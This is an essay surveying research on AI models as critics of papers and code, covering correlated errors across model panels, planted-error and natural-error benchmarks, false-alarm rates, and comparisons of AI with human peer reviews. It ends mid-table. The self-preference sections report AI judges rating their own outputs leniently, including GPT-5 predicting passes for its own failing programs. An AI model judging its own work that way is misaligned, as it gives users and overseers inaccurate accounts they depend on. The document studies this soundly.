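Some users and many researchers put the same question to several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

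The calculation uses a formula from survey research. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. With that correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the total above about 2.6. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families, with Claude and Gemini at the top. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their mistakes slightly more alike and reduced the total to 1.9.

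The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases.

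Some of those unanimous "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key was a majority opinion. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 votes, when the judges chose the better of two responses, a task with less disputable answers. By a rough estimate that treats people as interchangeable, ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks.

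An author can read every point from every critic instead of taking a majority vote, and a point that only one model raises may be the most valuable. If nine models together produce 30 distinct points, she has 30 things to check, however correlated their verdicts are. Kohli's result matters more when the models agree. If all nine accept her statistics, she has the equivalent of about two opinions, assuming the correlation in critiques is similar to what Kohli found. Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ on open-ended work such as code review.

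### Why a model might favour its own text

A model judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants. An early explanation was that models recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between one of their own summaries and one by another model or a person. All three favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. GPT-4 chose correctly 73.5% of the time when asked which summary was its own.

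The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own on one of the two collections of articles, but the swap made no clear difference on the other.

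A simpler explanation is that models favour predictable text, whether or not they recognise it as their own. A text has low perplexity for a model when the model assigns a high probability to each successive word fragment, as it usually does with its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity. If low perplexity causes self-preference, a critic would also favour equally predictable text by another model or a person.

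*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect between models from the same family. Models from four families judged pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. Answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, as answers from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the measured family preference by 61%. The researchers didn't change the predictability of any answer, so this reduction can't show that predictability caused the preference.

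Other evidence suggests that judges respond to authorship itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models judge selections that they or other models had made, which removed most clues from writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, it found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. Adding labels that named the author changed the scores for identical material, which predictability can't explain. Both explanations may be partly right, since a judge could respond to a name when it has one and to familiar prose when it doesn't. A user can avoid the first bias by not telling the critic who wrote the draft, but would have to rewrite the prose to remove the second.

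### Whether the preference is earned

A model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Each of eleven models compared its own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own.

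When the model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to favor their own answers more. For a user who asks a model to check its own draft, the 86% matters more than the 97%, because she needs a critic most when the draft is wrong.

That 86% could arise without favouritism, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On factual questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it gave its own answer a 62% chance of being the better one, and other models' wrong answers a 43% chance. Only the 19-percentage-point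 difference could be due to who wrote the answer.

Across 37,448 comparisons, an average of only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. The early evidence that models favour their own writing may therefore have come largely from ordinary judging mistakes. Some self-preference remained after the correction, mainly in larger models and on factual questions.

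Open-ended tasks have no definitive answer key, so they are harder to correct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gave its own answer and subtracts a "gold" judgment of that answer's quality. In the part of this work that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, the gold judgments were majority votes by three other models. At the average correlation Kohli measured, three models would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent judges, so their votes may contain shared errors. Awuni and colleagues compared judges from different model families on the same candidates, and found that a judge from the candidate's own family supported it 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Controlling for blind quality ratings by human researchers left the effect essentially unchanged on the items where the raters agreed.

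The largest recent figure for self-preference comes from code. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. On failed tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass for its own program as for one by an unrelated model. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its predictions correct, so its ratio may be large partly because it seldom made this mistake on other programs. Grouping the programs by how hard they were to judge lowered GPT-5's ratio to between 7 and 15 in the groups where it could be measured reliably.

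A shared error could produce this result without any favouritism. GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when writing a program and when judging it, as with the function that treated Saturday as a working day. Pombal and colleagues compared groups of similar difficulty, but did not give GPT-5 another model's program with the same mistake, as Roytburg and colleagues' method would require. Either way, the critic approves a program that fails. Hiding the author's name might reduce favouritism, but exposing a misreading takes an outside check, such as running the tests.

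On a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference on criteria describing faults than on those describing merits. That is a bad sign for critique, which means looking for faults, although they measured self-preference there against a vote of other models. Using panels of models reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have a model reason before giving its verdict. Reasoning substantially reduced the preference for wrong answers in Chen and colleagues' tests, had inconsistent effects in Roytburg and colleagues', and made no difference on the instruction-following tasks where Pombal and colleagues varied it.

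### Human, AI-written and mixed drafts

When a person has written the draft, the critic has no output of its own to favour. The critic's independence then depends on how far the person's mistakes correlate with the model's, which none of these studies measured on a draft. Models learn from human writing, so they probably share misconceptions that are common in a field. They are less likely to share an oversight peculiar to one author, such as the student's decision to divide her data by claim. If so, a model should be a more independent critic of a person's work than of another model's, but this inference has not been tested directly.

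Some evidence suggests that models undervalue human prose, since the summarising models showed their strongest preference against human-written summaries. But those models are now very old and were choosing between two short texts, and Roytburg and colleagues' correction casts doubt on how much of the general effect was real. If the bias extends to critiques, it could make a model recommend rewriting sound passages in its own style. Nobody has tested whether it would also produce more valid points or only more false alarms.

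AI judges are lenient towards wrong answers from similar models, and they sometimes approve their own failing code. It is reasonable to infer that they also miss more flaws in long AI-written drafts than in human ones, but the experiments used exam answers, short responses and programs. Since the user didn't write the text, nobody may suspect a flaw that both models overlook. The user gains most from the critic that is most accurate on that type of work. The labelling experiment also gives some reason not to tell the critic which model wrote the draft.

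Drafts that mix human and AI work are probably common, but none of these studies examined them. Suppose the student chose a flawed way to divide her data, and a model wrote the paragraph describing it. If AI critics are lenient because they rate familiar prose higher, the model's wording could lead them to miss a flaw they would have caught in her own rough version. If they are lenient because they make the same mistakes as the model, the wording should matter little, and they should be more likely to miss the model's mistakes than hers.

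An experiment could separate shared errors from self-preference by planting the same error in two versions of a passage, one in the author's words and one in a model's paraphrase, and comparing how often critics find it. A second pair would contain an error that a model had made, again in both wordings. In the meantime, the student can note which decisions and calculations came from a model, and have a person or a program check those even if the critic doesn't object to them.

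## Tests against errors that are known to exist

Planting an error also tests whether a critic can find a flaw that nobody has pointed out to it. Neither the prompt nor the limitations paragraph mentions the planted error, so a critic that reports it isn't repeating something it was told. The paper's authors can't have suspected the error either, because it wasn't in the version they wrote.

These tests compare a critique with a researcher's list of errors, not with the author's prior doubts. An author who reread her altered paper might spot the change in a minute. Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones because the rest of the paper still contradicts them. If somebody changed the fraud-detection student's sample from 180 claims to 810 in her abstract, her methods section would still give 180. Her own mistake with the shared customers leaves no contradiction, because she wrote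 every section believing she had divided the data properly. But planted errors can also be harder to find, and some researchers keep only those that a model has already missed.

### Flaws planted in conference papers

For its 2026 conference, the AI research society AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review, which just over half of survey respondents called useful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tests the system behind those reviews on a set of altered papers called SPECS. The model GPT-5.4 edited 120 papers from the previous year's conference to create 783 copies with one flaw each. The flaws concerned the paper's story (its problem and main argument), presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance.

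The review system ran on GPT-5 and had a separate stage for each of these five categories. It could run code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when judging significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Biswas and colleagues compared the final reviews with reviews from a single prompt. They also asked two people whether each flaw in a sample of 35 planted flaws was worth raising in a review.

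| Type of flaw | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the staged system | Worth raising, according to both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

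The staged system did worst on the two types of flaw that the human checkers most often considered too minor to mention. If a critic noticed a trivial change and left it out, SPECS would count that as a miss. The low score for significance may reflect planted flaws that were too minor as well as a weak critic, but seven examples of each type are too few to tell how much each contributed.

The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the flaws in that category, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so some of the flaws missing from the review had been found and then dropped. An author using a similar tool could ask for the intermediate findings too, because a point that the tool drops as minor may be one she hadn't considered.

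GPT-5.4 also decided whether each review had found the planted flaw. People checked 40 of those decisions and agreed with 39, so the scoring looks more reliable than the choice of flaws. Biswas and colleagues did not count false alarms in this test, so a system that found 64% of the flaws by raising five points per paper would get the same SPECS score as one that needed fifty, even though the first would be far more useful.

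### Errors that a model has already missed

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used planted errors that were meant to be hard to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed the main claims of papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, then rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. Each model discarded the errors it rated as too easy. A fresh copy of the same model, told that a claim had been broken, then searched the altered paper, and the researchers removed every error it found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained after this process.

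The final set has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error. Five models read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of papers, but it ranked the error in its top three in only 19.2% and first in 9.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.5% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%. Newer models have replaced all of these.

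The filtering explains part of the low scores. In the last round, the fresh copy of GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors (53%), and the researchers removed those 726. All five models also did worse on GPT-5's planted errors than on Gemini's. DeepSeek's model, for example, found 28% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or its filter may have removed more of the easy ones. If the filter is responsible, errors that one model misses are harder for other models too, which fits the earlier evidence on shared errors.

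Human checkers examined 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 to be genuine scientific errors. Nobody examined the other passages on the models' lists. GPT-5 typically listed nine passages per paper, and an author would have to read them without knowing how many were false alarms.

### False alarms on clean copies

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the models' training data. Each paper had three altered copies, with up to four errors per copy. The errors affected citations, calculations, mathematics and general consistency, and ranged from a changed second decimal place to percentages that added up to more than 100. The researchers also gave each critic an unaltered copy of every paper to measure false alarms.

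The researchers tested twelve critics, including their own system, Skepthical. It combines models from three companies with programs that check algebra and arithmetic, and it downloads cited papers to see whether they support the claims made about them. The researchers gave the single models either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or a 978-line set of instructions adapted from Skepthical's.

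| Critic | Planted errors found in astrophysics | Planted errors found in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
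| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

A user who simply asks for a review may therefore learn much less than she could from the same model with the long instructions. These more than tripled Gemini's detections in astrophysics and more than quadrupled them in machine learning. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read the paper and replied when given the one-sentence request. With the long instructions, it wrote programs to check the numbers and found 91% of the planted calculation errors in astrophysics.

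Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which had to download them, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other critic found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had covered more of that literature. Requiring a critic to look things up seems to help most in fields that its training covered less well.

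For most critics, fewer than 10% of the clear objections to the unaltered copies were definitely wrong, or false alarms. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 raised 69 clear objections to the 15 machine-learning papers, and nine were false alarms. That is four or five objections per paper on average, and about one false alarm for every two papers. With the one-sentence request, it raised 131 objections, of which 12 were false alarms. The long instructions therefore led to fewer false alarms but a higher false alarm rate, 13% compared with 9%.

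Mathematical objections were much less reliable than general ones. Across the stronger critics, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. An author who received a mathematical objection to a machine-learning paper would have been right to doubt it until she checked the step herself.

These rates probably understate how much checking a full critique requires. The researchers had a model select only the clear objections, and they did not count ambiguous cases as false. Skepthical's own mathematics module also judged the mathematical objections, so its mistakes could have raised or lowered those figures.

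### Mistakes that authors made themselves

Tests with planted errors can't measure how often critics find natural ones. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) searched 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries. Their checker used GPT-5 to find possible mistakes and then again to remove false alarms. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263. The other 17% were false alarms.

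One paper put the size of a dataset at 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The paper's authors and the conference's reviewers had missed the error. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the true size in training.

An author who suspects a formula is wrong usually corrects it before publication, so most of these mistakes were probably new to the people who made them, though nobody asked them whether they already knew. The researchers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, serious enough to affect results or mislead a typical reader.

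To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for all the papers, the average paper would contain about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.6, or 6.5, mistakes, and the checker would find about four. This estimate is rough because every paper in the hand-checked sample had at least one potentially serious reported mistake, and natural mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

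Some models report errors in nearly every paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three open models judged whether articles in eight journals had "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six journals. The answers depended more on the model than on the journal. Some of those verdicts may have been right, but an author could not have used them to tell whether her paper was worse than anyone else's.

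*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a collection of more serious natural errors. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had publicly acknowledged. Of these errors, 32 led to retractions and the rest to corrections. The best model in the original test, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. In four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images. Both models are now far behind the best available.

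Only 6.1% of o3's reports matched a known error. This figure is not comparable with the 83% that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, because only the acknowledged error counts as correct in SPOT, while people checking each point also count other real mistakes. Suppose a critique makes six points about a paper, of which one is the acknowledged error, four are real but minor mistakes and one is a false alarm. Its score would be one out of six (17%) on SPOT and five out of six (83%) if people checked each point.

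Most of the gap was probably real in this case. Experts checked o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports on a few of the papers and found only one genuine mistake missing from SPOT's list, a wrong unit of area. In a withdrawn mathematics paper, both models objected only to the one section that the fatal gap in the argument did not affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, but one was for the acid before mixing and the other for the final mixture. A student might spend a day on that objection, which a chemist would quickly dismiss.

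SPOT has its own bias, because it contains only errors that somebody noticed. It provides little evidence about errors that the authors and all their readers have missed, which are the ones an author most needs a critic to find.

### Why repeated checks find more

Running the same critic again often turns up different errors. On SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single attempt and 37.8% in at least one of four attempts. Different critics vary even more in the errors they find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93.

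For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. Spotting the student's shared customers also requires noticing what her draft leaves out. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many the combined critiques would contain.

Having a model read a paper many times can create a lot of checking for the author. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that raises ten points each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that the critical flaw is among them. Ten independent readings would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding the flaw, but the author would have about 100 points to check. Separate readings can also concentrate on the same passages and leave others unexamined.

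A model that reads a whole paper in a single pass may also accept a difficult claim without testing it. Checking a proof line by line requires a lot of written working, and a model can process only so much text at once.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool addresses these problems by dividing the work. One model splits the paper into parts by theme, such as theory or experiments, and gives more computation to the harder ones. Other models then examine each part in depth, with the full paper for reference. A final model merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch invented papers or theorems. In surveys by the team that built the tool, most authors who tried it before submitting to two conferences said it was helpful.

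Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) when given a single request, and the tool, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces on the single request, while the tool constructed a counterexample showing that the main theorem did not hold.

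The gain from 16 to 26 is a more useful comparison than o3's 21.1%, which Jayaram and colleagues also list, because o3's score covers all types of error and comes from stricter grading. A person on their team checked every grade in the new test. SPOT's papers and the public notices of their errors predate the test, so Gemini may have seen some of them in training, and the tool's web search could have found others. Jayaram and colleagues describe no step that rules this out.

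They argue that nearly all these papers' authors would have caught the error with the tool. That assumes the authors would have recognised the correct point among everything else in the report, and the test did not count the false alarms.

More computation helps with some kinds of error more than others. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests OpenAIReview, which keeps a running summary as it works through a paper. Compared with a single request, it found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. For altered mathematical symbols, the detection rate rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. A summary of earlier pages helps a critic notice that a conclusion goes beyond the results, but it adds little when the mistake is visible within one equation.

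### A fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint

Finding an error in real work is more persuasive in one respect than finding a planted one, because the error arose naturally and experts had missed it. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in detail. The cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had claimed in a preprint to have constructed a long-sought kind of SNARG. A SNARG is a very short proof that a computation is correct, which lets a phone check a large server's work without repeating it. They said their version needed only one standard assumption, that a certain problem about noisy equations is hard to solve.

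The researchers gave the preprint to an internal Google model. They told it to write a review, then criticise its own findings and revise the review twice. The instructions required it to check each derivation and mark any gap or unproven assumption. Woodruff and colleagues report no result for a simpler request on the same preprint, so it is unclear how much these instructions contributed.

The flaw was that Guan and Yogev's construction did not satisfy their definition. Their method uses random numbers to compress a long proof into a short digest, which they call a shadow. The definition requires two valid proofs that look the same in the part being inspected to have identical shadows for every choice of random numbers. The construction made the shadows identical only for nearly every choice.

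The argument for security relied on the stronger version, because it assumed that inspecting part of a proof determined a single shadow. But an attacker doesn't have to pick random numbers fairly. They could search for the rare ones that produce two different shadows and use the mismatch to pass off a false statement as proven, so the main theorem did not follow.

Two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, checked the model's review and confirmed that the flaw was fatal. Guan and Yogev agreed and added a note to their preprint. They also helped write the account of the case, which makes it unusually reliable.

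This case comes close to documenting an AI critique that was both valid and new to the researchers. Nobody had asked Guan and Yogev to list their doubts in advance, but as experts they would hardly have announced a breakthrough if they had suspected a fatal gap. The model found the gap by comparing two passages of the preprint, so an author can learn something important from a critic that uses only her own text.

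The collection also includes a counterexample to a conjecture about handing out items as they arrive. Other researchers had conjectured that one average could never exceed a certain sum, as a step towards a better guarantee. In the counterexample, which has three items and two recipients, the average is 122.6/6, or about 20.43, and the sum is 20.3. Anyone can check this criticism by redoing the arithmetic, without trusting the model that made it.

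Neither case gives a success rate, because Woodruff and colleagues set out to collect successes. The model's review of the cryptography preprint also contained less relevant objections, which the experts called noise, and the account doesn't give a count of them.

The next author who receives such a warning needs the missing numbers to judge how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model reviews 100 preprints, five of which have fatal flaws, and detects four of the five. If it also reports a fatal flaw in 20 of the sound preprints, only 4 of its 24 warnings are right, or 17%. If it does so for just one sound preprint, 4 of its 5 warnings are right, or 80%. The SNARG example could have come from either model.

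### Flaws in widely used software

Software flaws can be easier to confirm, because programmers can often exploit them in a test. In an invented example, security researchers use AI models to audit a popular programming language and report two critical flaws, and its developers release emergency fixes. The developers would presumably have fixed such serious flaws already if they had suspected them, so both were probably new to them. The researchers would deserve some of the credit for running the audits and reporting the results.

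Even a long list of such finds would not give a success rate. A hypothetical example is an AI company's public list of software flaws reported by its models, with 200 marked as fixed and 4,800 more sent to the software's maintainers.

Fixed entries make up only 4% of this imaginary ledger, but that isn't the share of reports that were correct. A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, while an unfixed report may describe a real flaw that a volunteer hasn't had time to repair, a trivial one or a false alarm. The maintainers may also have known about some of the flaws and decided not to fix them. To calculate the rate of new, valid points, the company would also have to record which reports the maintainers rejected, which flaws they already knew about and which searches found nothing.

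## Comparisons of AI reviews with human reviews

Researchers who compare AI reviews with human ones check whether other reviewers made the same points as the model, not whether the points are new to the author. They can therefore count a doubt the author already had as new, or a flaw she had never considered as overlap.

These comparisons still have advantages over tests with planted errors. They use flaws that authors really left in their manuscripts, and they compare AI criticism with the criticism authors would usually get otherwise, from colleagues or a journal's reviewers.

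### GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison, now dated, in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* They had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from Nature and its sister journals and 1,709 submissions to the ICLR conference. An automated pipeline split every review into separate points and matched those that raised the same issue. The figures for overlap between pairs of human reviewers are adjusted for differences in the number of comments.

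| | Nature journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's points that a given human reviewer also raised | 31% | 39% |
| A human reviewer's points that another human also raised | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4's points that at least one human reviewer raised | 58% | 77% |
| GPT-4's points about a different paper that a given human reviewer raised | 0.4% | 4% |

By this measure, GPT-4 resembled a human reviewer about as much as two human reviewers resembled each other. The journal version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), included a check by four people on 400 of the Nature papers. They found an overlap of 28% between GPT-4 and human reviewers and 25% between two human reviewers, so the result doesn't depend on the automated matching.

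The last row of the table comes from a test for generic comments. The researchers shuffled GPT-4's reviews among papers from the same journal and category, then compared them with the human reviews again. The overlap almost disappeared, whereas it would have stayed about the same if GPT-4 had mostly written remarks that would fit any paper.

Weaker models did much worse. On 500 of the Nature papers, Llama 2's reviews had a 7.5% overlap with human reviews and Falcon's had 7.8%, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

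GPT-4 was most likely to raise points that several human reviewers had raised. For the Nature papers, it matched 11% of the points made by one reviewer, 21% of those made by two and 32% of those made by three or more. It also overlapped more with human reviewers on papers that ICLR rejected than on those chosen for oral presentations. A flaw that several reviewers notice independently is probably real, but the author is also relatively likely to have noticed it. A high overlap rate is therefore better evidence that a critique is sensible than that it is new. Liang and colleagues separately surveyed authors about GPT-4's comments, but they had no record of which flaws the 4,805 papers' authors had already suspected.

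### Forty-five scientists grade the reviews

An overlap rate can't show whether the unmatched points are insights or mistakes. To find out, Kim, Yoon and colleagues had specialists grade human and AI points by the same rules for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 points about 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The papers covered physics, biology, medicine and related fields.

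The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three. They read the manuscript that the human reviewers had seen, not the published version. They could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for sites that might hold the published paper or its reviews.

For each point, a scientist in the paper's field first decided whether it was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance on a three-level scale. If it had at least some significance, the scientist decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A point passed all three tests if it was correct, highly significant and well supported.

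| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The scientists chose the best and worst human reviewers themselves. All three models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more often significant. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer in the last column was statistically significant.

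The instructions probably helped the models on this measure. The prompt limited them to five major problems per review, and they averaged 4.2 points. Human reviewers had no such limit and averaged 8.8, including remarks about typos and style. A human reviewer who listed only their five most serious objections would also have a higher share of significant ones, though Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the models. The models also had to quote evidence for every point, which human reviewers often don't do.

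The scientists could tell which reviews came from AI, so their opinions of AI may have influenced their grades. When two scientists independently graded the same points, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%.

### When two points count as the same

To count overlaps, Kim and colleagues divided each point into the part of the paper at issue (the target), what the reviewer thinks is wrong with it (the criticism), and whatever the reviewer offers in support (the evidence). Two points match if they have the same target and criticism, even if the evidence differs.

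Suppose one reviewer of the student's paper complains that her settings table shows that an older program wasn't tuned, and another complains that the same table doesn't explain its abbreviations. These points don't match, because they are different criticisms of the same table. If a third reviewer reads her code and finds that the older program wasn't tuned, that point matches the first reviewer's, because it is the same criticism based on different evidence.

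The researchers had 65,704 pairs of points to compare, so they used GPT-5.4. They first tested it on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand, using the scientists' comments. It correctly identified 61 of the 70 matching pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs (96.8% specificity).

Even a small rate of false matches can distort the count when real matches are rare. If 30 of 1,000 pairs really matched, a judge with these error rates would find about 26 of them and add about 31 false ones, so the apparent rate would be nearly twice the true one. The researchers therefore used a standard correction from medical screening, the Rogan-Gladen formula:

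true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Correcting for GPT-5.4's errors lowers the apparent rate of matches between two human reviewers' points from 6.0% to about 3.4% (95% interval 0% to 7.7%). The correction depends heavily on the three test pairs that GPT-5.4 wrongly matched. If it had wrongly matched six, the corrected rate would be zero. None of the test pairs came from two human reviewers, so GPT-5.4's error rates on such pairs are unknown.

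### Points that no human reviewer raised

After this correction, 26% of the AI points matched no point from any human reviewer. The interval is wide, from 16% to 35%.

| AI points | Correct | Highly significant, if correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by a human reviewer | 84% | 64% | 55% |
| Not matched | 82% | 58% | 48% |

The unmatched points were about as likely to be correct as the matched ones, so most were not made up. A smaller share of them were highly significant, which suggests that human reviewers had already found many of the most important problems.

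AI reviews made 4.2 points on average, including about one that no human reviewer had made. About half of those new points passed all three tests, so an author would get roughly one good addition to the human reviews from every two AI reviews. That is modest, but most papers already had three human reviewers, whose combined lists were much longer than the AI's. An author with fewer human reviewers would get more points from the AI that none of them had made.

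The prompt also included an instruction not to repeat limitations already stated in the paper, unless they were significant. An ordinary request for criticism contains no such instruction, and GPT-4o's reviews in the earlier comparison by Ye and colleagues often matched stated limitations. A typical user may therefore get more criticisms that repeat limitations they have already stated than these authors would have.

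GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't document its analysis fully enough for outsiders to reproduce it. A specialist agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because physicists at the CERN laboratory normally keep such material internal. A reviewer from the field would have little reason to mention it, and it is unlikely to have been new to the paper's authors, who must have known what they had left out.

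Another of GPT-5.2's points is more likely to have been new. In a paper on using neural networks to model electrons in solids, the main equation seemed to treat electrons with opposite spins separately, while the written algorithm seemed to multiply two identical terms. GPT-5.2 compared both with the authors' code, which allowed for more than one method, and concluded that readers couldn't tell which one the authors had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The specialist who graded the point said they don't regularly inspect code because it takes too long. Nobody asked the authors whether they already knew about the inconsistency, but they would probably have fixed it if they had.

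### What another critic adds

When Kim and colleagues compared points from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs matched. The figure was 3% for two human reviewers and 5% for one human and one AI. The high overlap among models fits the finding that their errors are correlated on tests with answer keys.

These percentages are shares of all possible pairs of points, so they depend on how long the reviews are. Suppose two reviewers have three points in common. If each lists four points, 3 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 19%. If each lists nine, 3 of 81 match, or 4%. The AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones and were meant to cover only the few most serious problems. The six- or sevenfold gap (depending on rounding) therefore exaggerates how much more the models repeated each other.

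Simulating different review panels gives a fairer comparison. The researchers did this for 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews each, and counted the points that only one member of each panel raised.

| Panel | Points per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Of those, passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
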